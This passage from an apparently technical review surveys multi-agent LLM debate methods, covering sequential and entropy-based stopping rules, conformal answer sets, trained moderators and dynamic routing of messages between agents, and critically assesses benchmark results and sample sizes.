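| 2 | 0.75 | 17.5 times | 2.86 | 3.76 |

After round 1, the total is about 0.9, so the debate continues. After round 2, it is about 3.8, above the threshold of 2.94, so the program stops. Neither score alone would have been enough to stop the debate. A first score above about 0.76 would have ended it after one round.

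The lower threshold stops the discussion when agents disagree strongly, before they have had a chance to resolve the disagreement. A first score of 0.20 puts the total at −3.93, which is low enough to trigger the stop. Morandi suggests passing such questions to a stronger model or a person. A designer who wants the agents to keep discussing them would have to remove the lower threshold or set it much lower.

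The test takes fewer rounds when the two curves differ more. In this simulation, a converged debate adds an average of 1.99 to the total per round, and the test takes about 2.4 rounds. When the curves overlap more, so that each round adds an average of only 0.70, the test takes about 4.7 rounds.

Wald's error guarantees assume that the scores are independent and all come from the same curve. Neither is quite true of a debate, where agents build on earlier rounds and may move from disagreement to agreement partway through. When Morandi simulated a correlation of 0.6 between successive rounds, the error rates rose to between 6.5% and 7.2%, not far above the 5% target. The simulations didn't cover debates that converge partway through.

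### The test on GPT-5, Claude and Gemini

Morandi then ran the test on real debates among GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with Claude also acting as the judge. These models are much stronger than those in most debate studies. Each protocol received the same 200 questions from each benchmark, though a few MMLU answers and one GSM8K answer couldn't be scored.

| Benchmark | Protocol | Accuracy | Calls per question | Seconds |
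|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Vote of three | 99.0 | 3.0 | 10.0 |
| GSM8K | Five-round debate | 99.0 | 15.0 | 42.2 |
| GSM8K | Sequential test | 97.0 | 4.1 | 12.1 |
| MMLU | Vote of three | 94.4 | 3.0 | 12.0 |
| MMLU | Five-round debate | 93.8 | 15.0 | 52.5 |
| MMLU | Sequential test | 94.2 | 32.0 | 116.1 |

The sequential test used 3.7 times fewer calls than the five-round debate on GSM8K but 2.1 times more on MMLU. No accuracy difference within either benchmark is statistically significant, since the standard error of a difference is about 2.2 percentage points.

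Five rounds of debate brought no measurable gain over one vote on either benchmark, so the stopping rule achieved its saving on GSM8K by cutting discussion that wasn't useful. The sequential test nearly always stopped after the first answers, which made it a vote of three plus one call to the judge. Accuracy on both benchmarks was also close to the maximum, which left little room for debate to improve it.

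On MMLU, the test failed because the judge's scores barely depended on whether an answer was right. For these runs, Morandi fitted one curve to debates that ended in wrong answers and the other to debates that ended in right ones. The average score on GSM8K was 0.38 for wrong answers and 0.85 for right ones, but on MMLU it was 0.95 and 0.93. Agents choosing from the same four options can agree as completely on a wrong letter as on the right one, so agreement scores don't separate the two cases. Wrong answers to arithmetic problems are more likely to differ between agents, which probably explains why agreement was a better guide on GSM8K.

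The two MMLU curves were so similar that each score added almost nothing to the total. The program therefore ran to the eighth round on 99.5% of questions without accumulating enough evidence to stop.

A designer can detect this problem before deployment by comparing the two fitted curves, which Morandi regards as the main practical use of the method. But the comparison is reliable only with enough failed debates. Morandi used 40 calibration questions per benchmark. At the accuracies in the table, only two or three of the MMLU questions would end in a wrong answer, and probably no more than one of the GSM8K questions.

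Adaptive stopping does not always improve on a fixed number of rounds. In *Do We Need Complex Topology Control?* (2026), a fixed cutoff at round three was about as accurate as adaptive stopping and used fewer tokens.

### Unanimous wrong answers

Many systems use no judge and stop when all agents give the same answer. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *From Debate to Decision*, measured how often this rule would end a debate on a wrong answer. Three agents, running Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B, answered 4,158 test questions from eight subjects of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question. They then revised their answers three times.

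The agents initially disagreed on 1,963 questions. On 469 of these (23.9%), they ended up unanimous and wrong. The share was 12.1% in mathematics and 34.8% in law. Including the questions on which they agreed on a wrong answer from the start, they reached a wrong consensus on 586 questions, compared with a correct consensus on 3,434. A unanimous final answer was therefore wrong about 15% of the time overall and about 25% of the time on LogiQA, a set of logic questions.

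The 23.9% measures the risk of stopping once the agents agree. A vote over their first answers would also have got some of these questions wrong, so the figure doesn't measure the harm done by discussion.

A finer measure of agreement doesn't remove this risk. Bilgin, Sami and Licato (2026), in *Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates*, stop a debate when the agents' votes are concentrated enough. Their measure is the entropy of the votes,

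H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of agents choosing option i. H is 0 when all agents agree and 2 when they are spread evenly over four options. The debate stops when H falls below a threshold that rises with the number of agents n:

threshold = H_max × (1 − e^(−0.14n)).

For three agents and four options, the threshold is 0.69. A two-to-one vote has an entropy of 0.92, so the debate continues until all three agree. For seven agents, the threshold is 1.25. A four-to-three split has an entropy of 0.99 and ends the debate, but a split of four, two and one has an entropy of 1.38 and doesn't, even though its leading answer is ahead by two votes instead of one. This happens because entropy depends more on how many answers have votes than on the size of the lead.

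Bilgin and colleagues tested this rule on 100 questions from each of four datasets, running each setting five times. With seven agents on MMLU-Pro, the rule had the highest accuracy of those compared, but only the Llama team's lead over a single agent was significant at the 5% level. Requiring unanimity did best for some five-agent teams on MMLU. On questions about legal contracts, a single agent beat three-agent debates that stopped at a majority (83.4% to 80.6% with GPT-5-mini). All of these rules depend only on the votes, so they can stop a debate whether the consensus is right or wrong.

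### Answer sets that expose doubt

Three agents can all choose option B while each still gives option D a 20% chance. Counting votes discards that doubt. Wang and colleagues' method, Conformal Social Choice, uses it. Every agent states a probability for each option, and the program averages these across agents and builds a set of answers that remain plausible. If the set contains exactly one answer, the system acts on it. If it contains several, a person chooses among them, and if it is empty, the whole question goes to a person.

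The designer uses questions with known answers to set the cutoff for plausible answers. Suppose the designer has 99 such questions and wants the set of plausible answers to leave out the right one at most 5% of the time.

1. Run the debate on all 99 questions and record the average probability that the team gave to the correct option.
2. Sort these probabilities and take the fifth lowest. Suppose it is 8%.
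3. For a new question, put every option with an average probability of at least 8% into the set.

If the team gives 88% to one option, 10% to a second and 2% to a third, the set contains the first two, and the system refers the question to a person. If the team gives 95% to one option and at most 3% to any other, the system acts.

The 5% limit follows from a ranking argument. If the new question comes from the same source as the other 99, its correct option is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. The set misses that option only if it lands in one of the five lowest places, which happens 5% of the time. The limit holds even if the agents' probabilities are inaccurate. If the agents are often confidently wrong, the cutoff falls and the sets get larger.

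After the last round, the cutoff in law was only 0.3%, and the average set contained 6.9 options. In mathematics, the cutoff was 26%, and the average set contained 1.01 options.

At the 5% setting, the method would have flagged a case for a person if its set still had more than one answer after the last round. This would have flagged 81.9% of the wrong-consensus cases and 31.9% of the correct-consensus cases. About 4% of the unanimous answers it didn't flag were wrong, compared with 15% of all unanimous answers. Its performance varied by subject. In law, it flagged 97.5% of the wrong cases and 95.9% of the correct ones, so it sent almost every case to a person. In mathematics, it flagged only 11.4% of the wrong cases.

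Simpler rules did about as well. One flags any question on which the team's top probability is below 95%. Two others use tuned cutoffs, one for the top probability and the other for the entropy of the averaged probabilities.

| Rule | Wrong consensus flagged | Correct consensus flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Answer set | 81.9% | 31.9% |
| Top probability below 95% | 79.4% | 26.8% |
| Top probability, tuned cutoff | 79.7% | 33.5% |
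| Entropy, tuned cutoff | 80.0% | 35.1% |

Most of the benefit therefore comes from simply asking agents for probabilities. The answer set adds the 5% guarantee and a short list of options for the person who takes over.

That guarantee doesn't cover a system that stops as soon as a set contains a single answer. Each round has its own cutoff, and the 5% limit applies to a round chosen in advance. Checking every round gives the system several chances to stop at a wrong answer. Four rounds could each miss the right answer on a different 5% of questions, so up to 20% of questions could have a faulty set in some round, and the system might stop at that round. One cautious fix is to allow each round a miss rate of only 1.25%, which keeps the total within 5% but makes the sets larger.

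The guarantee also does not apply to single-answer sets on their own. In practice, answers the system accepted before the last round were right 90.0% to 96.8% of the time, depending on the subject, compared with 67.9% to 94.9% when it stopped at unanimity. Wang and colleagues attribute the higher accuracy to the system declining to answer some questions, not to better reasoning. In law, the answers it accepted were right 90% of the time, but it found a single answer for only 6.2% of questions.

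### A bound that holds whenever the debate stops

*Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds*, a second paper by the same researchers (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026), addresses this gap by letting the user limit how often the system may act on a wrong answer. After each round, the system summarizes the debate using the team's top probability and its lead over the second option. It finds the past debates that were most similar at that point and calculates how often their leading answer was right. It then subtracts two safety margins, one for sampling error and one for differences between the past debates and the current one. If the result is high enough, the system acts on the leading answer. Otherwise it holds another round, or passes the question to a person if no rounds remain.

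The margin for sampling error is

√(ln(T × m/δ)/(2k)),

where T is the number of rounds, m is the number of neighbourhood sizes that the program tries, k is the number of similar debates, and δ is the tolerated chance that the bound is wrong anywhere. Because T is in the formula, the bound holds for all rounds at once, so the program may stop at whichever round it likes. In the experiments, T was 4, m was 3, δ was 0.03 and k was at most 512, which makes the margin at least 7.6 percentage points. If 97% of 512 similar debates had the right answer and the second margin is 2 points, the program can count on about 87%.

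The guarantee holds only if the margin for differences is large enough and the two numbers don't leave out signs that an answer is unreliable. The data can't fully confirm either assumption.

On the benchmarks where the system acted, it handled up to 84% of questions itself, and up to 96% of the answers it acted on were right. Its wrong decisions came to only 9% to 12% of the number the limit allowed. This is limited reassurance, because Wang and colleagues chose each limit partly so that the system would stay within a tenth of it on training data. The limits also had to be loose. With a margin of 7.6 points and another 5 points set aside for other errors, the system can never act unless the user tolerates wrong actions on nearly 13% of questions. On ARC-Challenge, the team's final answers were wrong only about 5% of the time, so acting on every answer would meet such a limit.

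As in the first paper, tuned thresholds could select answers of similar quality, but the bound lets the designer derive the stopping point from a stated limit instead of searching for a good threshold on each task.

### Training a moderator to stop and choose

The rules so far rely on signals that a designer picked. In *Meta-Moderator*, Hu, Wan and colleagues (2026) instead train a language model to make the decision. After each round, this moderator reads the question and the agents' latest responses. It either continues the debate for another round or stops it and writes the final answer, which can differ from the majority's.

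The training data came from recorded debates on 1,000 questions, half from GSM8K and half from MMLU. For each recorded round, the moderator could earn up to three points:

- one for a decision in the required format
- one for stopping when at least one agent had the right answer, or for continuing when none did
- one for a correct final answer, if it stopped

The training method, GRPO, samples eight decisions for the same round and makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The moderator needs the answer key only during training.

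In the main tests, two agents debated for up to five rounds. Hu and colleagues also tested versions in which the trained moderator only decided when to stop or only chose the answer, to measure the value of each job separately. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when all models were Llama-3.1-8B.

| Who decides | GSM8K | AMC | MATH-500 | StrategyQA | MMLU | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
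| Majority vote after the debate | 79.0 | 25.2 | 27.8 | 66.4 | 61.8 | 52.0 |
| Moderator chooses the answer after three fixed rounds | 81.8 | 24.1 | 28.0 | 62.0 | 63.6 | 51.9 |
| Moderator stops the debate, vote chooses | 79.4 | 24.1 | 29.4 | 66.2 | 62.4 | 52.3 |
| Moderator stops the debate, untrained judge chooses | 80.4 | 27.7 | 33.6 | 66.8 | 62.2 | 54.1 |
| Moderator does both | 83.8 | 27.7 | 35.8 | 72.0 | 67.2 | 57.3 |

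Choosing better when to stop added almost nothing if a vote decided the final answer, and choosing the final answer better added nothing on average if the number of rounds was fixed. Doing both added about 5 percentage points. This is probably partly because the team had only two agents. The moderator learns to stop when at least one agent is right, but if the other is wrong, a vote ends in a tie. Stopping then helps only if the final step can identify the better answer. After a fixed number of rounds, the agent that was right may already have changed its answer.

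The trained moderator returned more correct answers than the untrained one entirely because it chose better among the answers the agents gave. Across the five benchmarks, at least one agent gave the right answer at some point in 1,404 debates under the untrained moderator, which still returned a wrong answer in 185 of them. Under the trained moderator, slightly fewer debates included a right answer (1,362), partly because it stopped them sooner, but it returned a wrong answer in only 45 of those.

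The results are less impressive next to a single agent that reasons step by step. With Llama, the single agent averaged 52.8%, slightly more than the debate with a vote, and scored 83.4% on GSM8K, almost the same as the team with the trained moderator. With Qwen-2.5-7B, the trained moderator scored 29.4% on MATH-500 against 19.0% for an untrained judge, but it led by 3 points or less on the other benchmarks, except AMC, where the judge was slightly ahead. Small differences mean little here because most of the tests used 500 questions and AMC has only 83.

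Training also shortened the debates, since the untrained moderator often used nearly all the rounds it was allowed. But with two agents, the moderator raises the number of calls per round from two to three, so it lowers the total only if it cuts the number of rounds by more than a third. A smaller moderator needs less compute per call. When Hu and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model to moderate the 8-billion-parameter agents, the team scored 83.6% on GSM8K and 65.6% on MMLU, close to the results with the larger moderator, but its score on MATH-500 fell from 35.8% to 28.0%.

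## Changing who talks to whom during the run

A program can also change who reads whom after each round, using what the agents have just written. This is most likely to help when the agents do different jobs or hold different facts, because one agent may have what another needs. When identical agents debated the same question, random partners worked about as well as partners a program selected.

### Matching needs with offers

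*DyTopo* (Lu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) redraws the links between agents in every round. Its programming team has a researcher, a developer, a tester and a designer. Its maths team has one agent to analyse the problem, one to solve it and one to verify the solution. Each team also has a manager.

1. The manager sets a goal, such as choosing an algorithm or checking the code.
2. Each agent makes one model call, based on its role, the goal and the messages it has received so far. It writes a public message for the manager, a private message for other agents, a short statement of what it needs and another of what it can offer.
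3. A small language model turns each statement into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
4. The program compares each agent's need with every other agent's offer. If the similarity is above a threshold, it creates a link from the agent with the offer to the agent with the need. An agent can receive at most three private messages per round.
5. The program delivers the private messages along these links, and the recipients read them in the next round.
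6. The manager reads the public messages and either ends the run or sets a new goal. Its instructions allow it to stop only when there is a solution that has passed the team's tests or verification. The limit is ten rounds.

The agents write their private messages before the program creates the links. The researcher therefore never sees the developer's request, and the program can only forward something the researcher has already written. In the repair-manual task, by contrast, the agent with the manual received the error code first and then looked up the entry.

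### Working out a match

DyTopo measures the similarity of the two lists of numbers with the cosine. The program multiplies the lists number by number, adds up the products and divides the sum by the length of each list, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The result is 1 for lists that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones.

Suppose each list has only three numbers, for algorithms, code and tests. The researcher offers (1, 0, 0), the developer (0, 1, 0) and the tester (0, 0, 1). The researcher needs (2, 1, 2), the developer (2, 2, 1) and the tester (0, 4, 3). The developer's need has length √(4 + 4 + 1) = 3, so its similarity to the researcher's offer is 2/3, or 0.67. The program ignores matches between an agent's need and its own offer.

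| Agent with the need | Researcher's offer | Developer's offer | Tester's offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | – | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Developer | 0.67 | – | 0.33 |
| Tester | 0.00 | 0.80 | – |

A threshold of 0.4 creates three links: the developer reads the researcher, the tester reads the developer, and the researcher reads the tester. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 creates five of the six possible links, and raising it to 0.7 leaves only one, in which the tester reads the developer.

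Lu and colleagues report similarity scores from a programming task about palindromes. In round 1, the developer asked for an efficient algorithm and the researcher offered some candidates (similarity 0.52). In round 2, the tester asked for the developer's code and the developer offered it (0.77). Few links remained in round 3, and the manager ended the run.

A high score means only that an offer resembles what another agent asked for, not that the message is correct. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that misleading statements can send messages to the wrong agents and spread errors.

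### DyTopo's results

The tests covered four models and four benchmarks: short Python problems (HumanEval), contest programming (APPS), and two sets of hard maths problems (MATH-500 and Omni-MATH). One comparison linked agents at random, using as many links as DyTopo did. Another used AgentScope, a framework in which agents communicate in a fixed order through a central hub. The table averages the scores over the four models.

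| Benchmark | One answer | Agents without communication | Random links | AgentScope | DyTopo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 56.1 | 69.1 | 75.5 | 76.5 | 82.6 |
| APPS | 23.2 | 32.5 | 32.7 | 36.1 | 40.7 |
| MATH-500 | 44.6 | 57.5 | 63.6 | 65.4 | 74.6 |
| Omni-MATH | 20.7 | 26.8 | 29.3 | 35.0 | 43.9 |

DyTopo scored highest in all 16 combinations of model and benchmark. Its lead over the best alternative ranged from 0.9 to 17.1 percentage points and averaged 6.1.

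The individual leads are uncertain because each maths test used only 70 problems. One problem is worth 1.4 points, so the eight maths leads range from 1 to 12 problems. A score near 50% has a standard error of about 6 points, and only the largest maths lead is more than twice the standard error of the difference. Still, 16 wins out of 16 would be very unlikely if the methods were equally good.

Tuning probably explains part of the lead. Lu and colleagues varied the number of rounds and the threshold for one of the models, MiMo-V2-Flash. Accuracy peaked at five rounds on HumanEval (92.1%) and nine on MATH-500 (87.1%). The next table shows the effect of the threshold.

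| Threshold | Accuracy on APPS | Accuracy on Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 43.6 | 42.9 |
| 0.2 | 44.8 | 47.1 |
| 0.3 | 49.8 | 50.0 |
| 0.4 | 47.4 | 52.9 |
| 0.5 | 44.1 | 48.6 |
| 0.6 | 40.9 | 42.9 |
| 0.7 | 40.5 | 41.4 |
| 0.8 | 37.6 | 40.0 |
| 0.9 | 34.5 | 38.6 |

Agents receive many irrelevant messages when the threshold is low and miss useful ones when it is high. This model's four scores in the main results are identical to the best scores in these tests, which suggests that Lu and colleagues chose the settings on the same questions they used for the comparison. On APPS, AgentScope scored 48.4% with this model, so DyTopo beat it only at a threshold of 0.3. On Omni-MATH, where AgentScope scored 44.3%, DyTopo beat it at every threshold from 0.2 to 0.5.

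The budgets weren't equal either. These are the figures for MiMo-V2-Flash on HumanEval:

| Method | Rounds | Tokens | Seconds | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 1 | 635 | 1.5 | 86.6 |
| Four agents without communication | 1 | 2,835 | 6.7 | 88.4 |
| Random links | 5 | 15,783 | 34.2 | 88.2 |
| AgentScope | 5 | 19,520 | 39.8 | 90.2 |
| DyTopo | 2.6 | 9,453 | 22.3 | 92.1 |

DyTopo used fewer tokens than the other multi-round methods because its manager could stop early, while the others had to complete five rounds. Per round, it used about 3,600 tokens, more than the 3,200 for random links, so the saving came from stopping early rather than from choosing the links. DyTopo used enough tokens for about 13 agents to answer independently, but the independent team had only four.

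### Routers trained on results

DyTopo's matching rule needs no training and uses no feedback on whether a link helped. *TodyComm* (Fan, Tognoli and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a small network to choose the links. After each round, the network uses what each agent wrote and what that agent had read to score its usefulness as a partner between 0 and 1. A link's value is the product of the two agents' scores. If three agents score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, the link between the first two is worth 0.72, and the other two are worth 0.27 and 0.24.

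The program first removes agents with low scores. It then adds links in order of value, skipping any that would create a loop or exceed an agent's limit. The scores also set each agent's weight in the final decision. The network learns from whether the team's final answer was right and needs no labels showing which agents were unreliable.

Fan and colleagues tested TodyComm on teams of six GPT-4.1-nano agents over four rounds. In round 3 or 4, some of the agents started arguing for a particular wrong answer. The table compares TodyComm's accuracy with the best of four other methods: random links, links between all agents, and two methods that learn a graph before the run.

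| Benchmark | TodyComm, 2 unreliable agents | Best other method | TodyComm, 4 unreliable agents | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 72.1 | 69.3 | 64.7 | 53.4 |
| ARC-Challenge | 88.5 | 86.7 | 81.1 | 69.8 |
| GSM8K | 88.7 | 88.7 | 83.2 | 73.0 |
| OpenBookQA | 84.8 | 73.8 | 80.5 | 41.0 |
| MedQA | 61.0 | 67.0 | 57.5 | 45.7 |

TodyComm led on every benchmark when four of the six agents were unreliable, but with only two unreliable agents it tied on GSM8K and lost on MedQA. The results don't isolate the effect of routing, because the methods also differed in which agents contributed to the final decision. The other methods included every agent, even the unreliable ones.

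Fewer links could also help. With four unreliable agents, limiting each agent to one incoming and one outgoing link raised MMLU accuracy from 64.7% to 70.6%. A single undisturbed agent also scored 70.6%, so in this case the router prevented harm but teamwork brought no gain. Fan and colleagues leave teams of cooperative agents to future work.

In *Agent Q-Mix*, each agent chooses its own links in every round from six options:

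- work alone
- send its message to everyone
- send it to one other agent
- collect messages from everyone
- pass its work to the next agent for checking
- exchange messages with one partner

A program combines the choices into one graph. Training is difficult because the whole team receives a single reward, which depends on accuracy and falls with the number of tokens used. The training method, QMIX, uses a network to estimate the value of each agent's options, then combines these estimates into a value for the team. The team's value never falls when one agent's estimate rises, so each agent can pick its own best option and the combined choices will also have the highest estimated value for the team.

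Training used only 15 questions per subject. With GPT-OSS-120B, teams of three agents averaged 72.7% on seven benchmarks, compared with 68.6% for the software framework AutoGen, 60.4% for the best method that designs a graph before the run, and 55.5% for debate. The samples were again small. A 10-point lead on problems from HMMT, a student maths competition, was a difference of three out of 30 problems. On Humanity's Last Exam, a different model scored 20.8% with this method and 19.2% with the next-best frameworks, a difference of four out of 250 questions.

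The saving in tokens was larger. On 70 MMLU-Pro questions, the learned router used 112,000 tokens in total, while most other multi-agent methods used between 471,000 and 2.7 million. Its schedule had only two rounds for programming and general questions and three for maths. The main comparison doesn't include a team that picks among the same six options at random, so it's unclear how much the training contributed.

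### Graphs designed before the run

Other methods also learn which links to use, but they fix the graph before the agents start.

*Dynamic Generation of Multi-LLM Agents Communication Topologies with Graph Diffusion Models* creates a graph of who reads whom by starting with random noise and removing it step by step, as image generators do. The researchers first ran standard topologies on 50 questions and used the results to train a model that predicts a graph's accuracy and token use. For each new question, the generator takes 50 steps. At each step, it draws five candidate graphs and continues with the one with the best predicted balance of accuracy and token use.

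With four GPT-4o-mini agents, this method scored 94.1% on GSM8K. The score fell to 88.4% without guidance from the prediction model and to 89.7% when the generator picked among the candidates at random. Preparing the training data took about 400,000 tokens, roughly a tenth of what one run through the test set used. Four agents have only 12 possible links and 4,096 possible graphs, so the search is much easier than for a large team.

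AgentPrune, a pruning method, instead starts with many possible links, learns from the team's results which ones contribute little, and removes them. But a right answer doesn't show which links were responsible for it. *Graph-GRPO* (Cang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by trying 16 graphs on each training question. Each link's score is the share of the graphs containing it that produced a right answer. A link that appears in eight graphs, six of them successful, scores 0.75. Training makes links with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely. When all 16 graphs succeed on an easy question, every link scores 1, so the question doesn't make any link more or less likely.

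The method averaged 92.5% on six benchmarks with GPT-3.5, compared with 88.1% for AgentPrune and 87.5% for debate. A random graph averaged 85.3%, more than a chain (84.5%), a tree (83.4%) or a fully connected graph (82.2%). Evaluations of a learned graph should therefore include a random graph as well as these regular shapes.

Designing a graph for every question can itself take a lot of computation. *Learning Transferable Topology Priors for Multi-Agent LLM Collaboration Across Domains* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trains a generator on graphs that worked in several subjects and uses its output as a starting point for other methods. This reduced token use during answering by up to 40%.

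### Random partners among identical agents

*Do We Need Complex Topology Control?* tested whether choosing partners carefully is better than choosing them at random. Eight copies of GPT-4o-mini first answered each question independently. In every later round, each agent read the latest answers of two others and revised its own. After 14 rounds, a majority vote decided the final answer. Every routing rule gave each agent two partners, so the rules could differ only in which partners they chose.

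One rule chose partners according to how uncertain the team was, which it measured as

U = H/(2 ln n) + c/2.

H is the entropy of the agents' answers, calculated with natural logarithms, n is the number of agents, and c is the share of agents that changed their answer since the previous round. Suppose five of eight agents answer A, three answer B, and two have just changed their answers. Then H is 0.66, and U is 0.66/4.16 + 0.25/2, or about 0.28. When U was below one third, each agent read the same two neighbours as before. When U was between one third and two thirds, each agent read one fixed neighbour and one random agent. When U was above two thirds, each agent read two random agents.

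The learned rule was an adapted version of AgentPrune. The table shows average accuracy over five benchmarks (ARC-Challenge, ScienceQA, GSM8K, MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond).

| How each agent gets its partners | Rounds | Accuracy | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same two neighbours | 14 | 76.3 | 57,250 |
| One fixed neighbour, one random agent | 14 | 77.1 | 57,520 |
| Two random agents | 14 | 76.9 | 57,380 |
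| Rule changes after round 5 | 14 | 75.7 | 57,390 |
| Rule changes at random | 14 | 75.9 | 57,500 |
| Rule depends on uncertainty | 14 | 76.5 | 57,320 |
| Learned links | 14 | 76.3 | 57,590 |
| Two random agents | 3 | 77.3 | 12,360 |
| Two random agents, stop once the majority is stable | Varies | 76.1 | 13,820 |
| Two random agents, stop once the majority is stable and uncertainty is low | Varies | 77.2 | 18,600 |
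| Rule and stopping both depend on uncertainty | Varies | 76.8 | 18,840 |

All seven 14-round versions scored within 1.4 percentage points of each other. Stopping after round 3 used about a fifth of the tokens and was at least as accurate. Each round skipped saves roughly 4,100 tokens. Accuracy was close to its peak anywhere from round 2 to round 5, so round 3 is not the only good stopping point.

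The researchers repeated part of the test with three other models. The next table averages the results for ARC-Challenge, GSM8K and GPQA-Diamond.

| Model | Same neighbours, 14 rounds | Uncertainty rule, 14 rounds | Random partners, 14 rounds | Random partners, 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 74.0 | 74.9 | 74.4 | 77.1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 83.8 | 83.3 | 84.9 | 85.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 84.0 | 84.0 | 84.0 | 82.2 |
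| GPT-5.6 Luna | 78.9 | 77.8 | 79.3 | 82.0 |

Only GPT-4.1 had a lower average after three rounds than after 14, mainly because its accuracy on GSM8K was 91.3% after three rounds and 96.0% after 14. Designers should therefore test a short cutoff on their own model and task.

These tests could have missed a small benefit from careful routing. Most of the averages and standard deviations match what three runs on 50 questions would give, although the paper describes five runs. With samples that small, an average over five benchmarks has a standard error of about 2 points. The uncertainty rule also had little chance to affect the results, because the agents probably kept the same neighbours for most of the 14 rounds. Even a four-to-four split gives a U of only 0.17 if no agent has changed its answer.

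### Do the two results conflict?

DyTopo beat random links in all 16 settings, by an average of 10 percentage points, while the test with eight identical agents found no advantage over random partners. A plausible reason is that DyTopo's agents have different roles. A tester who doesn't receive the developer's code can't check it. If a program creates three random links among four agents, the tester has a one-in-four chance of receiving the code in each round and a 44% chance over two rounds. Matching creates that link as soon as the tester asks for code and the developer offers it. In a debate among copies of one model, every message contains an answer to the same question, so it matters much less whose message an agent reads.

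Different roles can also make the right links predictable. Lu and colleagues list typical statements from the maths team, in which the solver asks for an analysis and a plan, and the verifier asks for a detailed solution. A fixed chain from the analyst to the solver to the verifier would deliver the same messages without matching. AgentScope used a fixed order, but it also differed from DyTopo in its prompting method and couldn't stop early. The best test of whether the links need to change during the run would be a fixed, role-based graph with DyTopo's agents and manager, but the main results don't include one.

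Roles may not be the whole explanation, because the graph diffusion method improved accuracy with four maths agents that all had the same role. Its graphs could have different numbers of links, whereas every agent in the random-partner test read exactly two others. Identical agents may therefore benefit from the right number of links even if it doesn't matter which agents those links connect.

### Choosing the next speaker when facts are private

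Choosing whom to hear from should matter more when each agent knows something the others don't. Babu and colleagues tested their Consilience controller on HiddenBench, a set of tasks in which a group can find the best option only by pooling private facts. All agents read the whole discussion, so the controller decides who speaks next and what to ask for.

After each message, every agent reports how likely it considers each option. The controller combines these reports with measures of repetition, new evidence and the length of the discussion. It then chooses one of four requests:

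- **Challenge:** look for evidence against the leading answer.
- **Clarify:** explain the reason for a disagreement.
- **Seek evidence:** share one relevant fact that hasn't come up.
- **Route:** ask an agent that has said little for its most useful facts.

Challenges and requests for clarification go to the agent whose beliefs differ most from the group's average. The other two kinds of request go to the agent that has spoken least, because it is the most likely to have unshared facts.

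Across 12 models, a version with simple fixed rules averaged 83%. Agents that took turns in a discussion averaged 26%, and agents that had all the facts but didn't discuss them averaged 70%. Versions in which a language model or a small trained network chose the request averaged between 77% and 80%. The benefit was much smaller on a second set of tasks, about planning group travel, where the fixed rules scored 65% and taking turns scored 50%.

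As a safety check, the controller also tries all four requests in separate copies of the discussion before committing to one, and compares how each would change the group's beliefs. With four agents, this takes four new messages and 16 belief reports per turn instead of one message and four reports. Yet on the same 12 models, the fixed rules averaged 82% without this check, almost the same as with it. Accuracy also stayed high in Babu et al. when the system picked at random among the requests that passed the check.

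The choice of speaker seems to matter more. By the controller's own measure of progress, picking speakers at random made the discussion slightly worse on average, while matching the speaker to the request improved it. Accuracy also fell the most when the request to agents that had said little was removed.

Some of the improvement probably comes simply from asking agents for their private facts. A static protocol can do that too, as when Li and colleagues put every agent's facts into its first message. The models and tasks in the two studies differ too much to rank the approaches, but the static one needs no controller.
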